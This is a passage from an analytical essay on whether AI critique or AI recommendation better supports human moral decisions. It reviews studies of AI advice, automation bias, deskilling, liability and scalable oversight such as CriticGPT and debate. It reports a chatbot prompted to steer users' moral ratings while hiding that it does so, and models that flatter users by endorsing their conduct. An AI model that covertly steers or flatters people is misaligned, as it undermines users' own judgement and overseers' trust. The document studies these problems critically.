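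Wolff also reports large shifts in ratings towards the advice, but these are doubtful because participants gave no rating before receiving it. In this analysis, everyone who received altruistic advice had first chosen the selfish option, so the gap between the groups probably reflects their first choices.

The bridge dilemma allows a rough comparison between advice given after people choose and advice given before. In Wolff's study, 31 people who had chosen to push received advice against it, and 10 changed their minds. Of 103 who had refused to push, 5 changed their minds after advice to push. If everyone whose choice the advice supported had kept it, advising all 134 people to push would have left 27% in favour, and advising them all against it would have left 16%. The gap is 11 percentage points, compared with 43 or 54 for ChatGPT's advice in Krügel and colleagues' second experiment, where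 the advice came first. The studies differ in country, wording and whom they counted, but such a large difference fits the other evidence that an AI's answer influences people more before they have chosen than after.

Wolff's advisers gave a late recommendation, while an experiment from Kobe University comes closer to critique. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan to rate the sacrifice in the switch and bridge dilemmas on a six-point scale from definitely inappropriate to definitely appropriate. ChatGPT then argued against each person's answer, pointing out possible problems from several perspectives and avoiding emotional appeals. After this, 32% reversed their verdict on the switch and 37% on the bridge.

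People who were less confident in their first verdict, or found it harder to reach, were more likely to be swayed by the AI. General trust in AI made no difference. The 74 participants aged 65 or over changed their ratings more than the 56 students did in the switch dilemma. In the bridge dilemma, older participants with lower scores on a cognitive test were the most likely to adopt ChatGPT's position. Critiques may therefore have the most effect on the people least able to evaluate them.

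These reversal rates are more than twice Wolff's, but they don't show that critique persuades better than recommendation. Tamura and colleagues gave participants a fuller argument than two sentences, and counted a move of one point across the middle of the scale as a reversal. They also had no comparison group that reconsidered the question without ChatGPT. ChatGPT opposed every participant, so it told both those who approved of pushing and those who disapproved that they were overlooking something. If people on both sides changed their judgements, they can't all have been correcting a mistake.

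### Steering through questions

In Tamura and colleagues' study, participants could see that ChatGPT was arguing against them, but a chatbot can also influence people while appearing neutral. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built such a chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, and it closely resembled the Socratic assistant that some philosophers recommend.

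The 53 participants, mostly students in Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its typed replies. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the other four were about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the same act again, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time two weeks later.

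For the conversations about the acts, the model was prompted to be an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and to influence the participant's rating without ever admitting it. It had to lower ratings that started above 5 and raise those that started below 5. For a rating of exactly 5, it picked a direction at random.

The coach began by restating the act in neutral terms and asking for the participant's reasons. It then offered a comparison, introduced a few considerations that supported the chosen direction, summed up and finished with an open question. To make people stricter, it asked about foreseeable harm, the duties of someone's role, and alternatives that person had ignored. To make them more lenient, it asked about motives, pressure, missing information and whether the damage could be undone. With the manager, a coach could raise the rating by asking about the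 colleagues he passed over, or lower it by asking about pressure from his family, and both questions would be fair.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Steered towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Five minutes of questions made people stricter by about one and a quarter points or more lenient by half a point. Both shifts were statistically significant and lasted at least two weeks. Further movement after the first day was small enough to be chance, although the paper's abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed little and inconsistently.

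Participants rated the coach and the harmless chatbot as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants did not notice the steering. That is plausible, but a person can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it. Asking participants which way the coach had leaned would have been a better test.

A more serious problem is that the coach always steered towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. To check for this drift, the researchers also split the ratings from the harmless conversations into those above and below 5. These hardly moved during the session, so the coach probably did cause the immediate shifts. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in this comparison group fell as well, so some of the lasting move towards leniency may be ordinary drift.

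The harmless conversations also do not show whether steering was necessary. Discussing any act from several angles for five minutes might by itself make people's judgements less extreme. A stricter test would give some participants a coach that asked questions on both sides and others a coach that pushed them away from the middle.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of the missing evidence, because its two chatbots shifted people's judgements of the same dilemmas in different directions. One followed deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results. The other followed utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two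 weeks after that they judged them alone once more.

The researchers measured both moral inclinations separately, using a method called process dissociation. In its usual form, some dilemmas involve a harm that produces a better outcome overall and others a harm that does not. If a person rejects the harm in a share *i* of the first kind and a share *c* of the second, her utilitarian inclination *U* and deontological inclination *D* are

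*U* = *c* − *i* and *D* = *i* / (1 − *U*)

Someone who rejects 90% of the pointless harms and 60% of the beneficial ones has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of about 0.86. She considers outcomes but usually still refuses to do harm. Separate scores let researchers see whether a chatbot has strengthened one inclination or weakened the other.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from and barely changed the other. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Drift towards the middle can't explain these differences, since it would have affected both groups alike. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers instead of adopting a principle. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues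 found that the shifts carried over to how people evaluated social and political policies.

These results weaken the claim that questioning leaves people freer than advising. A person who answers the coach's questions does her own reasoning, but the coach chooses what she reasons about. Suppose an assistant asks the doctor what would happen to her patient's care if he stopped trusting her, how he would get to work and whether he has ever had a seizure at the wheel. She may well conclude that she is right to stay silent and feel that she reached that conclusion on her own. Questions about the cyclists on his route could have led her to the opposite conclusion, and she could have felt the same way about it.

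A doctor can see which option a recommendation favours, so she or a colleague can look for arguments on the other side. This protection is limited, because Krügel and colleagues' participants knew what the advice was and still underestimated its effect. If questions steer the doctor towards one option without her knowing, she loses even this limited protection. Questioning can reasonably be said to respect her judgement if the questions cover both sides, or if the system tells her which side they favour.

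Teng and colleagues instructed their coach to steer people. Most designers of a critic would not give that instruction, but a model with an unstated preference could choose its questions in much the same way. A hospital could check for this by collecting a few hundred critiques and counting how many questions favour each option.

### Approving of what the user has done

A critic can also fail by agreeing too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than people did. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's conduct 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The paper's chart labels suggest that the 48% means percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87%.

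The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent or copying a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

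Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot endorsed what half of them had done, at about the rate of commercial models, and disapproved for the other half. After eight exchanges, participants who had received approval felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. In letters to the other person, 50% of people who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. Yet people rated the approving replies as better and were more inclined to use the chatbot again.

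These figures compare approval with disapproval, so they don't show how far approval alone moves people. A comparison with a neutral chatbot would have helped, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. People could misread a mildly worded AI critic in the same way. If it gives the doctor a few balanced considerations and no clear objection, she may think it approves of her staying silent.

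*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) objects that Reddit is a poor standard of comparison because people go there to argue. The study instead compared a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, with ordinary people as advisers. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who received advice first stated a preference, then chatted with either the model or another participant. The model affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Both rarely challenged the plan openly (0% for the model and 3% for people).

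So models seem more sycophantic than ordinary people, not just more sycophantic than Reddit. In this experiment, that sycophancy had no detectable effect on behaviour. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. Affirming someone's existing plan may mostly leave it unchanged. Approval can do more harm in a quarrel, because people often apologise only once they start to doubt themselves.

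Maier and colleagues also asked the model how it would split the money itself, outside a conversation. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers attribute the difference to the model accommodating the person it was talking to.

An assistant that critiques decisions is especially prone to flattery because the user's decision is part of its input. The model can infer from the doctor's note what she would like to hear, and it can repeat her own reason back to her. Developers also train models partly on user ratings, and users rate approval highly. An assistant that makes a recommendation from only the facts of the case has less information about what the user wants to hear. But people often reveal their leanings when they ask for advice, so recommendations are only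 somewhat safer.

Some obvious remedies don't work. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies affected people's judgements about as much in a machine-like tone as in a warm one. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence. The researchers propose that regulators require pre-release tests for sycophancy, that developers train models for users' long-term interests and that people learn to recognise flattery. They did not test these proposals.

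Their disapproving chatbot shows that a designer can make a model stop endorsing users, but a critic that disapproves of everyone is only a devil's advocate. It would be better to keep the doctor's decision from the model at first, as in the two-run design that stores an assessment before the comparison. In another version, the model would write the strongest objections to reporting and to silence, and rate how serious each one is. The doctor would then see the objection to her own choice, with its rating. The model could not soften it to please her because it would not know what she had chosen.

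### The missing comparison

No study found so far directly compares critique and recommendation on moral decisions. Tamura and colleagues note that earlier experiments mostly presented an AI's output as advice or as a moral evaluation, while their own tested only counterarguments. Comparing results across these experiments is risky because they differ in timing, length, dilemmas and participants, as well as in the kind of AI output.

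To compare the two directly, researchers would ask all participants to decide first, then give each of them a recommendation, a critique or only time to reconsider. The cases could be like the doctor's and include real professional guidance. The recommendation and the critique would be the same length, come from the same model and use the same reasons. Participants would rate their confidence in each decision.

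In each case, a coin toss would determine which side the AI favoured, regardless of the participant's decision. When the AI agreed with the participant, the recommending AI would say so and the critic would report no serious objection. This would prevent sycophancy and show how much each kind of agreement raises people's confidence.

Planting an error in half the texts would show whether people respond to the quality of the reasons. Suppose recommendations changed 25% of opposing decisions when the reasons were sound and 20% when they were faulty, while critiques changed 20% and 8%. Critiques would persuade fewer people overall, but their success would depend much more on whether the reasons were sound.

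Such an experiment would have to be larger than most in this field. If one mode changes 15% of opposed decisions and the other changes 25%, researchers need about 250 such decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that one mode helps people distinguish sound from faulty reasons better, also by ten percentage points, takes roughly four times as many decisions. Fewer participants would be needed if each judged several cases.

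Two weeks later, participants would decide a new case without any AI, to test whether they had learned to look for what they missed the first time. They would say which side they thought the AI had taken, to reveal any hidden steering. They would then explain one of their decisions to a colleague who did not know which group they were in, and the colleague would judge whether the explanation answered the best objection to the decision.

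The decisions participants make should have consequences if possible. They lose nothing by changing their answer to a trolley problem, because nobody has to live with the result. Maier and colleagues promised to divide the money as the winner had decided. Researchers can't carry out participants' decisions about patients, but they could ask clinicians to decide a case and then defend the decision in front of colleagues, which would give the clinicians something to lose by changing their minds.

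## Whether the person stays in control

Whether the assistant critiques or recommends, the doctor herself picks up the phone or doesn't. Her control over the decision depends on what else she could have done and whether she knew enough to do it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for oversight that reduces risk. The overseer must be able to change what happens, and must know enough about the situation and the available options. She must have enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out, which a bored or exhausted person may lack. She must also want to do the job properly. The first three conditions make her morally responsible for the result, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has the right intentions.

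Competence and time matter because the other conditions depend on them. A trainee who doesn't know the epilepsy rules can't tell when the system has them wrong, and a doctor with only ten seconds has no time to check. In practice, the doctor needs four things, and each mode puts them at risk in a different way.

| What she needs | Recommendation mode | Critique mode |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to decide otherwise | She can reject the answer, but may have to justify it | She can keep her decision, but may have to answer objections |
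| Information | The system selects the facts behind its answer | She starts from her own facts, and the system adds to them |
| Competence | She can approve an answer she couldn't have reached | She has to reach an answer, even if she isn't ready to |
| Time | Approving takes seconds, but checking takes minutes | She needs time to decide, and more to deal with the comments |

A person can have formal authority over a decision without having real control. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave its output alone if they think they couldn't justify overriding it. Critiques could create the same problem if a doctor has to write an explanation only when she keeps her decision, because giving in would be the quickest way to finish. A hospital could remove that incentive by also asking doctors who change their minds to write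 a sentence explaining why.

The modes differ mainly in whose answer is reviewed. In recommendation mode, the person reviews the machine's answer, and a doctor who studied the case leaves the same record as one who clicked "approve" without reading it. In critique mode, the machine can't start until the person has entered her own answer for it to review. This guarantees that a human judgement exists, provided that no other software drafted it, but she may not have thought carefully. She could type "don't report, he'd stop trusting me" in five seconds just to see how the critic responds.

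She also has to decide whether the critic's objections are sound, even though it would be convenient for her if they weren't. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar but stronger conflict, in which a manager must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them.

### When the critic has nothing to say

An omission error occurs when someone overlooks a problem because an automated aid did not report it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and other psychologists studied these errors in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and her colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they have.

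*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect with software that worked as a critic. In the study, 120 medical students in their final two years entered prescriptions for nine invented patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. After a student entered a drug, the software could raise an alert. In some scenarios it correctly flagged the dangerous drug, in others it missed that drug and flagged a safe one, and in the rest the students worked without it.

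| | Student missed the dangerous drug | Student left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct checker | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect checker | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against the software's drug reference, but many evidently didn't. Interruptions and more complicated cases made no significant difference.

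On these figures, students would overlook more dangerous drugs with the checker than without it only if the checker missed more than about 59% of them, so even a mediocre critic can be worth having. But this calculation ignores the safe drugs that patients would lose, and people would probably trust a checker less if it missed that many dangerous ones.

Silence may not be the whole explanation, because the incorrect checker also raised a false alarm every time. Some students may have assumed that the alert covered the only problem in the case. Similarly, if a moral critic objects only to a missing line in the doctor's notes, she could easily conclude that the rest of her decision is acceptable.

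Some reassurance from silence is reasonable. Suppose that 30% of decisions have a certain fault, and that the critic flags 80% of those decisions and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it stays silent, the chance of the fault falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9%.

But if the critic cannot detect the fault, the chance of a fault is still 30% after it has stayed silent. The critic can detect that the doctor forgot to warn the patient, but it may well be unable to detect that she underrated the danger because she likes him. The doctor sees the same green tick for both kinds of fault.

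Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, call this problem "AI Omission Trust" and argue that making people decide first does not protect them from it. They imagine a hospital where an AI finds 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays, and radiologists must record an independent assessment before seeing what the AI flagged. When the AI finds nothing, this requirement does not apply, and the radiologist looks less closely. If she misses a nodule, the hospital's records show only human error.

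Karraz and Shahin have no data on this, and their example depends on a rule that covers only flagged X-rays. If the radiologist had to record a reading of every X-ray before learning whether the AI had flagged it, the lack of a flag could not influence that reading, though it could still discourage her from looking again.

A designer can make the critic's silence less misleading by replacing the green tick with a list of what the critic checked. For the doctor, the list might read: "I found no problem with the dates or the record of your advice. I did not assess whether the risk to other road users is acceptable."

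### Relying on the checker in advance

The doctor may be less careful from the start if she knows that a critic will review her decision. Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", a term from Parasuraman and Manzey. When a system has worked without problems for a while, people turn their attention to other tasks. This is partly rational, since attention is limited.

How much harm carelessness does depends on which mistakes the critic can detect. Suppose a doctor working alone forgets to warn 10% of her patients about their legal duty. A critic that catches 80% of these lapses reduces the figure to 2%. If she becomes careless and forgets 30% of the time, the critic still brings it down to 6%, so her patients are better off than when she worked alone. But if she also starts misjudging the danger to strangers in 30% of cases instead of 10%, and the critic can't detect that mistake,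 all the extra errors remain. Carelessness does the most damage in the parts of a decision that a critic is worst at checking, which for the doctor are probably the moral ones.

Lyell and colleagues' experiment can't show how much of the harm came from this kind of carelessness, because the students knew in advance when they had a checker. In a better test, researchers would tell half the participants beforehand that a critic will review their decisions, tell the other half only afterwards, and compare the quality of the two groups' first decisions. According to Sterz and colleagues, training that exposes people to a system's errors can also help them spot such errors later.

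### Which concerns reach the user

A single number can control how many objections a critic raises. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in computer code. For each piece of code, the system generates up to 28 critiques and selects the one with the highest value of

*r* + λ*n*,

where *r* is another model's prediction of how highly people would rate the critique, *n* is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is a setting that the developers choose. A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training AI models.

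With code, a developer could at least count the real and invented bugs at each setting, but with a moral critic, someone has to decide how many unnecessary remarks about a patient's wages are worth one useful warning about a cyclist. The doctor who receives the critique has no part in that moral judgement.

The threshold can also differ between concerns. A hospital that fears lawsuits might have its critic mention every risk to the public but only severe damage to a patient's trust. Each comment could be fair, and no single one would reveal the imbalance, but over the years the doctor would hear far more about public risk than about patients' trust.

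Removing the threshold would leave her with too many comments to read. The hospital could instead publish its thresholds and let doctors open the objections that fall below them.

### One critic for many doctors

If all the doctors in a country use the same critic, their decisions may become more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) illustrates this with a small study. Four people used the same AI critique to help them rate a paper submitted to a machine learning conference, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and so few ratings, the narrower spread could be due to chance.

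Better evidence comes from a study of AI suggestions rather than critiques. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. This labelling is subjective, and people working independently often disagreed. Those who saw labels suggested by a language model shifted strongly towards those labels. They also felt more confident, though they worked no faster.

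Uniformity is sometimes good. A patient's chance of losing his licence shouldn't depend on which doctor he sees, and professional guidance exists partly to prevent that. But where informed people disagree, uniform decisions make an open question look settled, and any mistake the critic makes affects everyone who uses it.

Uniformity also makes second opinions less useful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. Voting helps because people make different mistakes. If the doctor's colleague uses the same critic, he may well miss whatever she missed.

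The type of help seems to matter, though. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the same search results and quotations without the AI's verdict, a majority vote still raised accuracy on the hardest sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%, because the raters did not all make the same mistakes.

### What happens to moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that relying on machines will weaken people's moral skills over time. As Landes and colleagues present her argument, acting well takes effort and "discerning attention to the morally salient features" of a situation, and people acquire these abilities through practice. If a machine does the work, the abilities fade, much as people who always follow GPS directions get worse at finding their way. Losing a sense of direction may not matter much, since it is only a means of getting somewhere, but Vallor holds that moral skill is valuable in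 itself, so getting better at something else can't make up for losing it.

Readers who reject that last step still have a practical reason to worry. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* contrasts the loss of a narrow skill, such as mental arithmetic, with a broader decline in reasoning and judgement. Most people can manage with slow arithmetic because calculators are reliable. Language models are less reliable, and people need judgement to notice their errors.

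Nobody appears to have measured moral deskilling directly, but there is evidence of possible deskilling in medicine. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps during colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

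The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could explain part of the drop. If the AI did cause it, the finding matters for critique mode too, because detection software notices some things for doctors but leaves the decision to them. A moral critic does the same when it points out that the doctor has forgotten the other road users. She would keep practising how to weigh their safety against her patient's trust, but might get worse at remembering them without help.

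Feedback can also teach. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with such software performed better in later colonoscopies, although the study covered only six endoscopists. The share of visits that drew a red alert from AI Consult on the first review also fell from 45% to 35%, which may reflect learning. Beginners may learn from the software what to look for, but experienced doctors may start to look less carefully.

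Critique mode has an advantage over recommendation because the person attempts the task before seeing what she missed. It also leaves a record of first decisions. A hospital could use this record to check whether, after a year, doctors are less likely to mention other people at risk before the critic prompts them. If they are, the hospital could switch the critic off for a month and tell the doctors it is off. Those who had only been relying on the critic should recover quickly, while those who had lost the skill would need longer.

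### When people supervise AI

People also use AI critics to supervise AI. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If the raters overlook a type of fault, the model can learn to produce answers that look good but have that fault. The rater is reviewing a machine's answer, as in recommendation mode, and a critic can help by pointing out its faults.

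In an early test at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in summaries of texts. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by a model. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, with a fault that was hard to spot. The person who wrote each misleading summary later judged whether the faults that others reported in it were real.

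| Misleading summaries | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported faults judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid faults reported per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The critiques helped considerably, but people still missed more than half of the planted faults. The share of invalid reports hardly changed, but people reported more faults overall, so the number of invalid reports rose by about 70%. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise a flawed answer without being able to explain the flaw, which is another reason not to treat a lack of criticism as approval.

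CriticGPT followed two years later. To test it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. It also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, though still more than people working unaided. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), raters sometimes made mistakes after seeing an invented bug.

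McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on training answers that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because people saw critiques only for the answers it had flagged, and those critiques may have persuaded some of them that there was a fault.

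Jain and colleagues later studied what raters should see. An AI checked 1,918 factual statements, and raters took over the 280 it was least confident about. On those, showing raters only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled raters when it was wrong. With only the evidence shown, raters and the AI together reached 91.3% accuracy across all the statements, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

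In a later round, when the raters had become better at the task, the evidence no longer helped them. Those who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, did worse than raters with no help. A system that improves oversight at first can weaken it later, so developers have to keep testing it.

Another approach has two AIs argue opposite sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI that argued for one answer produced no improvement (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Its final score was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Jain and colleagues' raters did not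 benefit from a shorter form of debate.

All these methods may also become less effective as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that tested four forms of oversight. Debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

Value-laden judgements are harder still to oversee. Many oversight methods split a difficult question into smaller ones that a person can answer, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, and experts may disagree about them. Checking facts doesn't solve this, because an AI can present true evidence in a way that steers how people interpret it, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debate on subjective and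 moral questions and found models more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If two copies of a model debated whether the doctor should report her patient, the side the model favoured would have an advantage, whether or not it was the better one.

Jain and colleagues argue that humans will remain necessary because people are right by definition about human preferences. This holds only if the preferences people report are their own. Schroeder and colleagues found that a language model appeared to perform significantly better when scored against labels from people who had seen AI suggestions than against labels from people working alone. Similarly, if raters read a model's critique before making a moral judgement about an answer, their agreement with the model may show only that it influenced them. Raters should therefore record a moral judgement before they see any critique,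 and developers should keep that first judgement even if the rater later revises it.

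## Who answers for the decision

A record of first judgements also matters when a decision ends badly and somebody has to answer for it. Suppose the doctor stays silent, and two months later her patient has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. People may blame her, make her explain herself or sue her, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, the GMC could ask her for an explanation and accept it, while the cyclist could blame her without having a legal claim against her.

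An AI assistant could have played four different parts in her silence.

| How she came to stay silent | Who seems to blame | What she has to explain | What a court might make of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI recommended silence and she agreed | Partly the AI and the hospital that supplied it | Why she found the advice sound | The advice helps her mainly if it fitted accepted practice |
| The AI recommended reporting and she refused | Mostly the doctor | Why she rejected the advice | She had a safer option in front of her |
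| She planned to report, and a critique about her patient's trust changed her mind | Partly the AI and the hospital | Why the objection outweighed her first reasons | She had already seen the danger |
| She planned silence and kept to it after a critique about other road users | Mostly the doctor | Her answer to the objection | She knew of the danger, but a good answer shows that she weighed it |

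Experiments give some support to the first two entries in the blame column. The last two entries are guesses, because the experiments used recommendations and warnings, not critiques with reasons.

The doctor has to explain herself in all four cases, but the hospital and the developer should have to as well. The hospital chose the assistant and decided which objections it would raise, and the developer should know how often the assistant misquotes guidance.

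It is uncertain in England whether the doctor owes the cyclist compensation. No statute obliges her to report the patient, and courts have been reluctant to make doctors liable to anyone but their patients. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), a woman who might have inherited Huntington's disease from her father lost her case, but the High Court accepted that his doctors had a duty to weigh his confidentiality against her interests. The cyclist's claim would be weaker, because the doctor could not have known whom her patient would hit.

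### Whether advice works as an excuse

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested whether people punish a selfish choice less when the decision-maker was advised to make it, and whether it matters if the advice came from an AI. Decision-makers could take 100 points for themselves, or take 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or another participant recommending one of the two choices. A separate group of 633 Americans then learned what the advice had recommended and what each decision-maker had done. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

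These evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice. They spent about a fifth less (4.34) on those who had followed selfish advice and about an eighth more (6.12) on those who had ignored generous advice. The punishment was almost the same whether the advice came from an AI or a person, but evaluators held selfish people more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a person's.

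Evaluators seemed to punish people slightly for ignoring advice. They spent about half a point more on punishing generous people who had rejected selfish advice than on punishing generous people who had followed generous advice, although both groups had made the same choice.

An extra 0.7 points of punishment cost the decision-maker only about 8 pence. Evaluators judged every combination of advice and behaviour in turn and answered reminder questions about the advice, which probably made them focus on the advice more than usual. They also had a clear idea of which choice was selfish. The doctor's silence isn't selfish, so rejecting advice to report would probably count against her mainly with people who already thought she should have reported.

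### Doctors who disagree with the AI

Miller saw a possible legal advantage in critiquing, but the best-known liability experiments concern recommendations. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, told 2,000 American adults about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

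*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. It included German hospital doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American juries decide for themselves which side's experts to believe.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
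|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected that advice and gave the non-standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the non-standard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected that advice and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

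Comparing the two doctors who gave the standard dose isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI. In 2020, the doctor who gave it against the AI's advice scored 1.22 points lower than the one who followed the advice. In 2023, the gap was only 0.42 among Americans and 0.24 among German doctors, and the German gap could easily be chance. Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a replication, and the overall pattern did recur. But the penalty for disagreeing with an AI seems to have shrunk considerably, unless the difference comes from how the two studies recruited people.

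In every group, doctors who rejected advice to follow standard practice got the lowest average rating. The doctor in England would be in the same position if she rejected a recommendation to report when the danger to others was serious enough for the GMC's guidance to favour reporting. An American doctor whose state leaves the choice to her would be freer to disagree.

Radiology experiments have tested AI warnings rather than treatment recommendations. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists who missed an abnormality. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, published by AZmed, a company that sells such software, reports that 72.9% of participants in that study held the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged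 a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms reduced the first figure to 48.8%.

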